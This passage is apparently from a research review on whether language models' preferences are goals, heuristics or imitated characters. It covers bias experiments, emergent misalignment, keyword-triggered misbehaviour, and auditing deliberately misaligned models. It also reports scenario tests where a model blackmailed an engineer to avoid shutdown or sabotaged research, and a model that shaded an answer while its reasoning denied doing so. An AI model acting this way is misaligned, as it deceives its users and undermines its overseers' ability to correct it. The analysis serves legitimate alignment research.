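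Pretraining may also matter more than the fourth study suggests. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own set of example instructions and on the other's. They measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models fine-tuned on the same instructions.

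These results are compatible with Cheung and colleagues'. Itzhak and colleagues also report scores on three biases for each model before and after its original fine-tuning. One is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, T5's score went from −0.03 to 0.50 on a scale from −1 to 1, while OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. Fine-tuning thus brought out a bias that was barely visible before, in opposite directions in the two models. The cross-training suggests that pretraining contributed much to such differences. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned on example instructions rather than the human ratings that Maier mentions, so they may also have missed the step that produces the moral biases.

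A defender of imitation could argue that fine-tuning selects a character, as Marks and colleagues propose, in this case a cautious adviser who would rather let harm happen than be blamed for causing it. This would explain why the chatbot has an omission bias and the base model does not. It explains the "no" habit poorly, because a cautious adviser who tells you not to leave the call would have no reason to also tell you not to stay on it.

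A researcher could test the argument by letting the model answer in its own words, since Huang found that free-text decisions largely avoid the effects of the answer format. A cautious character should still recommend inaction unusually often. If the preference for inaction disappears along with the "no" habit, both were probably heuristics tied to the yes-or-no format. The researcher could also ask the model to play someone reckless, which should reduce the caution but might leave the "no" habit in place.

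### Order effects and added details

People's moral judgements also change with the order and wording of questions, and Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether models' judgements change more. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) found a far larger order effect in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o than in people who had taken part in an experiment, published in 2019, about men and women in various professions. Whether the man or the woman came first had no significant effect on people's judgements. Excluding variation due to other factors, order accounted for about 0.2 per cent of the variation in people's judgements, 12 per cent in Claude's and 27 per cent in GPT-4o's. The models cannot have copied the order effect from these people, though they may still share the human tendency named in the title.

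Other exaggerated reactions are better explained by imitation. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* presents a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform. When the researchers described the harm that a ban would prevent, people's choices shifted moderately, while some models reversed their preference completely. Mentioning "sleepless nights and anxiety" also reversed the choices of some GPT-4 and Claude models.

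If the added harm raised people's support for a ban from 45 to 55 per cent, a model that copied the majority would switch from never supporting the ban to always supporting it, even though human opinion had shifted only modestly. To test whether copying the majority explains a model's reversals, researchers could compare dilemmas where people's majority changes with those where support shifts by the same amount but the majority stays the same. A model that copies the majority should reverse only in the first group, while one that overreacts to emotional words should reverse in both.

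### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

The match with human behaviour is closer in choices between gambles. One gamble might offer an 80 per cent chance of $10 and another a 25 per cent chance of $32, so both are worth $8 on average. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose the safer gamble of such a pair but put a higher price on the riskier one, an inconsistency called preference reversal.

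A 2026 experiment gave 28 pairs of this kind to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. In separate conversations, each model chose between the gambles, set a selling price for the safer one and set a selling price for the riskier one. Each model received every question ten times in each of three prompt formats, at both its lowest and highest reasoning settings. The experiment also included eight pairs in which one gamble was plainly better, for a total of 25,920 calls.

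Let *p* be how often a model chooses the safer gamble, and *q* how often it gives that gamble the higher price, counting a tie as half. The inconsistency rate is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

If a model chooses the safer of two gambles 80 per cent of the time and prices it higher 35 per cent of the time, and its choices and prices are independent, it will show the classic human reversal 52 per cent of the time (0.80 × 0.65), choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher. It will show the opposite reversal 7 per cent of the time (0.20 × 0.35), which brings the total reversal rate to 59 per cent.

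In the main format, the average reversal rate was 48.4 per cent at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7 per cent at the highest. The first figure is close to the 50 per cent expected from a model that chose and priced at random, but such a model would make each kind of reversal in 25 per cent of cases. At the lowest settings, the four models made the classic reversal in 38.9 per cent of cases and the opposite one in 9.5 per cent. At the highest settings, the figures were 25.4 and 5.3 per cent. Inconsistency was low on pairs where one gamble was plainly better, so the models could compare gambles when the chances and the prizes did not favour different ones.

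The author suggests three possible causes:

- **Attention.** A choice may draw attention to the chance of winning, while a request for a price in dollars draws attention to the prize in dollars. Psychologists have proposed the same explanation for people.
- **Several modes.** The model may have several ways of answering, each coherent in itself, and the prompt may affect which one it uses.
- **Learned examples.** The model may have read about preference reversals and be reproducing the pattern.

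All three explanations predict that models will choose the safer gamble but price the riskier one higher. The experiment can't separate them because it used gambles like the classic ones and asked every question in a separate conversation. Two of the follow-ups that the author proposes would help. One is to ask for the choice and the prices in the same conversation, where a model that stayed in one mode throughout should stop reversing its preference. The other is to use gambles unlike the classic ones, since a model that had learned from examples should reverse less on unfamiliar gambles.

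To test whether attention contributes to the reversals, a researcher could ask what chance of winning $20 would be worth as much as each gamble, instead of asking for a price. If the models focus on the feature of a gamble that is measured on the same scale as the answer, this question should draw their attention to the chance of winning. The safer gamble should then look better, and the reversals should become less common.

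A model's bias would be imitation in the narrow sense only if the model learned it from human examples. An uneven focus on prizes and chances would be a heuristic, even if people use it too, because training could have produced it in the model independently. A match with a human bias is therefore weaker evidence of imitation than it may seem.

### When models recognise the experiment

Most comparisons between models and people are hard to interpret because models are trained on descriptions of the classic experiments and their results. A model might give the same answer as people because it learned a human habit from ordinary text, or because it memorized the participants' answers.

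There is good evidence that models know published psychological tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires. The models could recall the questions, understood the scoring rules and could adjust their answers to reach a chosen score. Such knowledge makes results like those in *A moral Turing test* harder to interpret. People are known to be less willing to push someone in front of a trolley than to sacrifice someone impersonally, and two early GPT-3.5 models reproduced this pattern. The dilemmas came from earlier published research, so the models may have been trained on both the dilemmas and the findings.

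The 20 dilemmas in Huang's experiment were also established, and Huang considers it plausible that the models' training data included them. This matters less for the main comparisons, which test the same model on the same dilemma in different wordings. Memorizing the usual answer would not explain why a model changes its answer when the order of "yes" and "no" changes.

Researchers can test whether a model recognizes an experiment by varying how familiar the experiment is. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic experiments both in their textbook form and with invented content. Bose either named the experiment in the prompt or presented it as a routine task. One was Solomon Asch's conformity test, in which participants judge the length of lines after hearing several other people give the same wrong answer. Bose puts the human conformity rate at about 37 per cent.

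OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B never conformed when the prompt did not name the experiment. When the prompt did name it, the model conformed 83.3 per cent of the time with lines and 39.2 per cent with invented strings of symbols. In some answers it gave the correct length but then followed the group. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. gpt-oss-120B seems to have been playing the part of an experimental subject, though Bose points out that the words "conformity experiment" might also work as an instruction to conform.

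Llama 3.3 70B seems to have memorised the particular experiment. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, the model conformed 46.2 per cent of the time when the task used lines, but only 3.8 per cent when it used symbols. A general tendency to please the group should have affected both versions of the task.

Bose tested other biases on gpt-oss-120B alone. The model showed no sunk-cost effect, which is substantial in people and leads them to continue a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. It showed a framing effect, in which describing the same outcomes as gains or losses changes the choice. This effect depended on the prompt naming the experiment, and invented content made it stronger. A model that had simply absorbed human biases from ordinary text should have shown these effects even when the prompt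 didn't name the experiment.

Unfamiliar content can make a bias hard to identify. Bose also tested anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. The number did not affect the model's answers about facts it had learned, but its estimates of quantities for invented goods followed the number almost completely. Following the number could be a bias, but as Bose notes, it could equally be a sensible use of the only information available.

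Testing a model on new stories about ordinary life avoids this difficulty. Abdel Haq and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 before their survey of human choices was public, so the model could not have memorised the results. Their stories were about work, marriage, money and illness, which were common subjects in its training data, so it did not have to rely on hints in the question.

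## Whether a model acts on the preferences it states

Most of the experiments so far end when the model has answered. A model that always picks a clinic over a library might have a goal that concerns clinics, or it might only have learned how to answer such questions. Researchers can test this by having the model write funding applications for both. A goal should affect any behaviour that can bring about the outcome, so a model with a goal that concerns clinics should write a better application for a clinic than for a library. If the model has only learned how to answer the questions, its applications need not differ in quality.

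The imitation explanation leads to a less definite prediction. A model playing someone who cares about clinics should write the application as that person would, but people often don't do what they say they would. A mismatch between stated preferences (what a model says it would choose) and enacted ones (what it chooses when it must carry out the choice) is still evidence about which explanation is right.

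### Offering a model what it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated Mazeika and colleagues' procedure in four domains. The outcomes were numbers of lives saved in three domains (by religion, nationality and animal species) and political policies in the fourth. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every combination of model and domain.

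Each model then had to write an essay, a grant abstract, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese for a competition. According to the prompt, if the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome such as saving 1,000 people from terminal illness. The outcome offered came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged the entries without seeing the offers.

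The preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the writing. To check that the test could detect a difference, Zhou and Ackerman also made three other changes to the prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Share of decided comparisons won by the changed version | Reliable improvements, out of 28 pairings of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred outcome instead of a less preferred one | 51.2% | 0 |
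| A plea for maximum effort | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| A harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | – |

The first row is weaker evidence against a goal than it seems. In three of the four domains, the less preferred outcomes were also rescues, often of one person or animal instead of many. A model that wants to save lives should do its best in both cases if extra effort has no downside. Comparing a valued outcome with no outcome is more informative. Zhou and Ackerman found no improvement in that comparison either, even when the prize was saving 1,000 human lives.

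The plea for effort produced clearly better entries than a standard prompt, while promises of preferred outcomes did not, so the models were not simply doing their best already. The standard prompt did include an incentive, a promise to fund care at a children's hospital. The plea may also have changed the models' idea of what the judges wanted, since it made their entries longer and their vocabulary rarer. A model could be trying to win with an ordinary essay and write a more elaborate one only when told that an ordinary essay won't do.

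The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but their written reasoning on the essay task rarely expressed any doubt. Their writing also got worse when the same kind of prompt involved harmful outcomes. This is weaker evidence of belief, because training teaches models to avoid helping with things like bioweapons, and they could react this way without believing the offer.

Training may also have separated a model's effort from how much it cares about the result. If developers reward good writing whatever the prompt promises, a model will learn to write equally well for a prize it likes and a prize it doesn't, but it could still have a goal that affects its decisions. Zhou and Ackerman cite an experiment by Slama and colleagues (2026) that fits this explanation. In it, models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but the results for task performance were mixed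 or null.

### When the answer itself decides the outcome

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which the model's answer determines the outcome, whereas writing a better essay only raises the chance of winning. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold and to a bad cause if it was below, or the other way round. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when there was no bet, so a model that ignored the bet would favour the good cause half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured it about 90 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent.

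These donations were as hypothetical as the sponsor's prizes, so disbelief alone is unlikely to explain Zhou and Ackerman's result. Kimi K2.5 took part in both experiments, and the stakes shifted its estimates but not the quality of its writing.

The user had asked for the most accurate estimate, so the models were also acting against their instructions. In one answer, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million spots to 36 million, which helped the good cause because it was below the threshold of 40 million. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly wrote that the bet would not influence it. This mismatch is in the opposite direction, because the model acted on a preference while denying that it was doing so.

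It's less clear that these models were pursuing a goal such as helping charities. The effect was at or near its strongest when no charity was involved and the only consequence of an estimate on the wrong side was that the user and a friend would have to run 200 metres naked. A rule such as "give the number that leads to the nicer ending" would explain this. A researcher could test that explanation by making the number that spares the user the run also send money to the bad cause, and then varying the amount of money.

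Betley and colleagues also found that stated preferences affected choices that were supposed to be random. GPT-5.5 rated 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a group of friends asked it to pick one of two activities completely at random. Its ratings correlated at 0.82 with how often it picked each activity. When it could use a clock to randomize its choice, it often decided what the digits meant only after seeing them, and the correlation was still 0.53. When it had a tool that tossed a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14.

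A habit limited to preference questions would not produce this. However, GPT-5.5 may have been picking what it thought was best for the friends. Its own ratings usually explained its picks better than its ratings of what would benefit the user, but the two sets of ratings were too closely correlated to rule that out. In a further exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, so effort may depend on the outcome when completing the task directly causes it.

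### Choosing a task and then doing it

Models may not believe that their choices have consequences, and researchers can avoid this problem by making the consequences real. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them name one and then start on it in the same reply. The consequence therefore always followed, unlike the threatened deletion in Mikaelson and colleagues' points game.

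In the first experiment, a model chose between a shorter version of a task and a longer one with twice as many items. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models generally chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones. The difference was larger in more capable models.

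In the second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. The team used 180 questions from Quora, in nine categories, and 20 "leisure" questions, which a language model wrote to prompt the sort of essay that models produce when they can write about anything. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions, followed by requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. All 20 models tended to avoid recommending products and making ethical judgements. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically large enough for it to choose the favourite 97 per cent of the time.

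The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The team estimated that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about 14 per cent of the time. The models preferred questions with a distressed tone, so they weren't avoiding unhappy people.

The third experiment used work tasks from GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. Models preferred professional, scientific and technical work and tended to avoid real estate, retail and finance. They agreed less about tasks than about questions. The median correlation between two models' rankings was 0.53 for tasks and 0.79 for questions.

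More capable models had fewer preference cycles among the questions (a correlation of −0.67), which extends Mazeika and colleagues' finding to choices that models carry out. Some of these cycles come from position bias. For Llama 3.3 70B, being listed first multiplied a work task's odds of being chosen by 257. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and −0.25 for work tasks, and the latter was no longer statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, since a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable for measuring coherence, but anyone trying to infer a model's goals needs to know whether the cycles came from the options themselves or from their order.

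### Did training produce these preferences?

Wang and colleagues argue that many of these preferences are "emergent", meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. Developers want models that will do tedious work and answer users' questions, so an aversion to tedious work and a taste for abstract reflection seem accidental.

This may be true of what developers intend, but training can reward things they did not intend. A list of 160 temperature conversions gives a model 160 chances to make a mistake, while a crossword clue is seldom simply wrong. A model rewarded for correct answers could therefore learn to prefer short lists when the answers can be checked. Researchers could test this with a task that is tedious but almost impossible to get wrong, such as copying out a word 80 times. If the model still prefers the shorter version, the risk of error does not explain its preference.

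A model's tendency to avoid unwelcome truths is even easier to explain. If the people who rate its answers mark down bad news, training will teach the model to avoid giving it. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe this avoidance as flattery that training has hidden.

The preference for leisure questions partly comes from how the team made the questions. The team started from what models write when left alone, so a model that picks these questions is picking the text it was already most likely to write. One question asks what is so special about fungi, which is close to a request to explain a concept, the category the models preferred next.

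Pretraining is another possible source, since people find sorting lists dull and say so in writing. The team didn't test base models or people, so their results can't distinguish imitation of people from a preference that arose in post-training. The aversion to real estate is harder to explain in any of these ways, but the tasks differ in many respects besides the occupation.

A model can consistently act on a preference that is not a goal. Wang and colleagues define a preference as a disposition to choose certain tasks, and a rule such as "pick the shorter list" meets that definition. A model with a goal of avoiding tedium should also plan ahead to reduce it. For example, it should agree to convert ten temperatures now if that would spare it from converting 100 later, whereas a model with a simple aversion to temperature lists might refuse.

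Models' stated motivation for tasks predicts which ones they choose to do. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their motivation for individual tasks and, in separate sessions, chose one of two tasks and did it. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher than the other on average. When it switched, the ratings did not differ significantly, as we would expect if the options were nearly equal and noise decided the choice. However, the models could have been rating how well they expected to do.

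### What a model's diagnoses imply about its values

The studies described so far compared rankings with actions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead inferred numerical values from a model's decisions and compared them with the values it reported. The models diagnosed heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children.

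A decision depends on beliefs as well as values, so they measured the beliefs separately. In one conversation, the model gave the probability *p* that a patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy, or deferred the decision. Each option has an expected cost:

- **Ill:** (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm.
- **Healthy:** *p* × the cost of a missed illness.
- **Defer:** a fixed cost.

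Suppose a false alarm carries a penalty of 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.5. For a patient with a 10 per cent chance of illness, the expected penalty is 0.9 for answering "ill", 0.4 for "healthy" and 0.5 for deferring, so the model should answer "healthy". If a missed illness were ten times as bad as a false alarm, the expected penalty for "healthy" would be 1 and the model should defer. A model that reports this second set of preferences but still answers "healthy" is not acting on them.

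Yamin and colleagues assumed that a model picks each option with a probability proportional to *e* to the power of minus its expected cost, and looked for the costs that made the model's decisions most likely. Only the ratios between costs are meaningful. They then counted how often the cheapest option was the one the model had chosen, first using the costs it reported and then the fitted ones:

| | Costs reported in general | Costs reported for the particular patient | Fitted costs |
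|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

The team chose the fitted costs to match these same decisions, so they fit about as well as any costs of this form could. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the reported costs fit far worse. The costs Llama reported for each patient did almost as well as the fitted ones, but neither set described its decisions well.

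A good fit does not show that a model was weighing costs, either. Some models deferred almost every time in some settings. A fitted cost of deferring close to zero would reproduce this, but so would a rule against diagnosing strangers. The question's wording makes such a rule more likely to affect the answers, because the model had to answer "no" to whether it could make a decision in order to defer, and Cheung and colleagues found that many chatbots lean towards "no" anyway.

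The fitted costs also changed when the prompt included a probability, even the model's own earlier estimate. Models then deferred less, as though the cost of deferring had risen. If a model's values are fixed, seeing its own estimate shouldn't change the fitted costs. But the models were told only that the probability "has been estimated", so they could have taken it for a second opinion. The sample answer to whether the model could decide also changed, from "No" in the original prompt to "Yes" in the prompt with a probability, and some models may have copied it.

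Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved towards the specified ones, but often by too little or too much, and sometimes they moved the wrong way. A model that can't reliably apply costs it has just been given might also fail to apply its own, so the mismatch between its reports and its decisions could reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of values.

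### Short answers, long answers and games

A model's values can appear to differ between two kinds of answer even when neither has any consequences. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared short and long answers from five families of small models. For the short answers, a model chose between two actions in each of 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each action came with a set of values. For example, disclosing an illness came with honesty and courage, while concealing it came with privacy. They rated the values with a method designed for team games, which raises the rating of every value on the chosen side.

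For the long answers, the model wrote five, ten or 20 arguments about a dilemma, starting with those that reflected its highest-priority values. Another model identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, though post-training modestly improved the match. Long answers with five arguments also agreed poorly with those with ten or 20.

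Measurement error could explain much of this. The correlation between two noisy measures is roughly the true correlation multiplied by √(*r*₁*r*₂), where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are each measure's correlation with a repeat of itself. If both are 0.5, a model with the same values in short and long answers would show a correlation of only about 0.5. Nair and Wang point out that OLMo 7B, whose long answers varied a great deal between attempts, also had one of the weakest matches between long and short answers. The order of arguments is also an odd measure of values, since a writer may open with the point that is easiest to explain.

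A difference that is always in the same direction is harder to attribute to noise. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences inferred from standard one-off decisions with preferences inferred from strategic games. Models put more weight on their partner's payoff in the one-off decisions than in the games. Every model also appeared to value the environment highly in the one-off decisions and much less in the games. The one-off questions may prompt a model to answer as a considerate person would, while a game prompts it to play well. But a move in a game also depends on what the model expects its partner to do, so a model that predicts badly could look selfish.

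### Which mismatches count against a goal

Before treating a mismatch as evidence against a goal, a researcher has to check that the model was answering the intended question. A model in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment may only have been judging which outcome was better news, as GPT-4o-mini seemed to do with the $30 question. If so, ranking 1,000 rescues above one didn't imply that it would work harder for them. The researcher could ask whether it would write a better essay for 1,000 rescues than for one. If it says no, its writing doesn't contradict anything it said. If it says yes and the essays are no better, it has at least mispredicted its own behavior.

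Suppose instead that an agent controls a budget of $10,000. However the question is worded, it says it would rather fund the clinic than the library, and it correctly explains that the money will go to whichever it selects. It then selects whichever is listed first on the form. Misunderstanding, disbelief, lack of skill or a conflicting instruction would not explain this. The agent could have selected the clinic just as easily, so this is strong evidence that it has no goal of funding clinics.

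If the agent had selected the library every time, wherever it appeared on the form, its actions would still contradict what it said, but they would fit a single ranking. The researcher should then consider whether the agent has a goal other than the one it states, and test whether it also favours libraries in other tasks.

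## How the pattern changes with training, scale and reasoning

The tests described so far use a model as its developers released it. A researcher can also retrain the model on one kind of choice and check which of its other choices change.

Take the agent that says it would rather fund the clinic but always selects the library on the form. Suppose a researcher trains it on thousands of such forms until it selects the clinic. The three explanations predict different side effects:

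- If one goal lay behind the agent's choices and the training changed that goal, the agent should now favour clinics everywhere. It should write better applications for them and recommend them to users who never mention a form.
- If a separate heuristic governed the forms, the agent should choose differently on forms and behave as before elsewhere.
- If the agent was playing a character and the training selected a different one, such as a public-health official, that character's other habits should appear too. The agent might start quoting vaccination rates, which a goal of funding clinics would not explain.

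A narrow change is only limited evidence against a goal, because an agent with a goal could learn to make an exception for forms. A broad change can also mislead, because heavy training may create a goal or character that wasn't there before. Training a second copy of the agent equally hard on forms about something else helps show how much its choices change after any training at all.

### Giving a model an assembly's preferences

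Mazeika and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, in which a randomly selected group of people deliberates on a public question. They simulated the assembly by drawing profiles from US census data, having language models answer as the people described, and recording how the answers to each question split. They then trained Llama to reproduce the splits.

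Llama agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2 per cent of test questions before the training and 90.6 per cent afterwards, a drop of about two-thirds in disagreements. Llama's political bias also shrank visibly. On open questions, it named the option with the highest fitted utility 30.0 per cent of the time, down from 36.6 per cent before the training.

The model evidently learned more than a list of answers. But the test questions were the same kind as the training questions, and on the open questions, which are closer to free decisions, the model followed its ranking slightly less often than before. The experiment also can't distinguish new values from better imitation. The target was a crowd of simulated people, so a model that had only become better at predicting what the average American would say should score just as well.

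### Bad advice in one subject

The best-known example of a broad change comes from the insecure-code experiments that Jan Betley and colleagues published in 2025. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts that Turner and colleagues later produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Models trained on different narrow datasets also changed internally in nearly the same direction, which separate heuristics about medicine and money would not explain.

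*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traced the broad misbehaviour caused by fine-tuning on bad data to a small set of internal directions. These directions existed before the fine-tuning and were shared across four unrelated subjects. Blocking them during fine-tuning prevented the misbehaviour, and adding them to a model without this fine-tuning produced it. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misbehaviour worse. This makes sense if the model infers what sort of author would write such data, because someone who gives bad advice in four fields is more likely to be malicious than someone who does so in one.

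According to *Knowingly Wrong*, Soligo and colleagues (2026) offer a less psychological explanation, arguing that models learn the broad behaviour because training reaches it more easily than the narrow one. If so, a broad change shows what was easy to learn and may not reveal any value the model already had.

The change is also uneven across questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some test questions brought out much more misbehaviour than others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards. A single new goal should affect every question it bears on, so anyone who thinks the training produced one would have to explain this variation.

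Dubiński and colleagues (2026, also summarised in *Knowingly Wrong*) trained models that misbehaved only when particular keywords or contexts were present. After the bad data was diluted or harmless training was added, the models passed general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original data. This resembles the router Marks and colleagues describe, in which a simple cue selects the character.

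*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the cause of the spread as an open question. It also cites evidence that the usual scores shift substantially when the same answers are graded with a different judge or threshold, and that these scores don't separate misbehaviour from a general loss of ability. A model damaged by training may give poor answers on every subject without having acquired a new character.

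### Training on reasons and training on the test

The same logic applies when the training is meant to improve a model. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on a fault in Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. They tried several kinds of training data, whose size they measured in tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text:

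| Training data | Tokens | Average rate of misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

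In the last row's training data, the model gave thoughtful advice to a user who could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Although the model only gave advice in this data, the training changed what it did when it faced a dilemma itself. A rule about giving advice would not explain that change.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, while the model that had learned from the advice had the best overall score. Released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, has a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaves in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. Models trained on these scenarios seem to have learned something close to a heuristic for resisting temptation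 in situations that look like the test.

Teaching reasons doesn't seem to be enough to make good behaviour carry over, since the larger set of scenarios apparently contained reasons too and still didn't help on the audit. The distance between the training data and the test may matter as much. The quality of the answers also matters. In a final step, Claude rewrote each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training.

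Some results suggest that the model was playing a character rather than pursuing a goal. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. If the whole network had valued honest research, the name shouldn't have mattered. Kutasov and colleagues think that when a situation is unlike a model's safety training, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continues it the way stories about AI tend to go.

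Researchers tested this by changing the stories in the training data. They trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on fiction in which AIs behave admirably, then on ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Even so, models with this training gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully taken on the character.

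Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning, but the models ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they were supposed to behave. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an agent's choices don't determine its values. Similarly, the choices in the fine-tuning examples didn't determine what these models learned from them.

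Other teams have found narrower effects. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the benefits of similar documents tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning, and did not carry over to realistic conversations and agent tasks. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. We would expect such narrow effects from a bundle of heuristics, but also from a router if the training improved only one of its characters.

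In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked in longer conversations and on a benchmark the agents had not trained against. A model that becomes more honest across several tests of honesty has learned more than the answers to one test, but the improvement doesn't show that its other values have changed.

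### Planting an objective and looking for it

These experiments would be easier to interpret if someone knew what the model had learned. Researchers can come close to this by planting an objective themselves and asking investigators to find it. Marks and colleagues described an early experiment of this kind, an auditing game, in 2025. Kutasov and colleagues mention one of its findings, that training a model on some of a character's traits led it to show the others too.

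In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. They gave it to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and they could succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave. Because the tool works on internal activity, their success is little evidence of whether the model's inconsistencies would have been enough to reveal the misalignment.

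Planting an objective in a model would be a good way to test the inference from inconsistencies. A team could train three copies of a model to give the same answers to a list of funding questions. The first would learn from documents that describe a goal, the second from examples that tie each answer to a cue, and the third from stories about a character. Investigators would then try to identify each copy using only its answers to new questions. Their success rate would show how far to trust the method. The experiment would also measure quantities such as the chance that a goal-directed model changes its answer when a question is reworded, which an earlier example assumed to be 0.05.

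Such a test has two weaknesses. A planted goal may be tidier than anything ordinary training produces, and the training may not plant what the team intended, as Li and colleagues' results suggest. The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained already provide a partial test, since the researchers knew which cues mattered. The problem did not show up in general tests, so an investigator who looked for inconsistencies without including the right cue would probably have concluded that the models were well behaved.

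### Systematic and random errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's failures change when it is larger or reasons for longer. They wanted to know whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal.

They split a model's average error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. With squared errors,

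error = bias² + variance.

Suppose several agents should each send exactly $100 to a clinic, and each repeats the task many times:

| | Payment | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Always $90 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | $90 or $110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | $80 or $100, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |
| Agent 4 | $99 or $101, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

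The last column shows what Hägele and colleagues call error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

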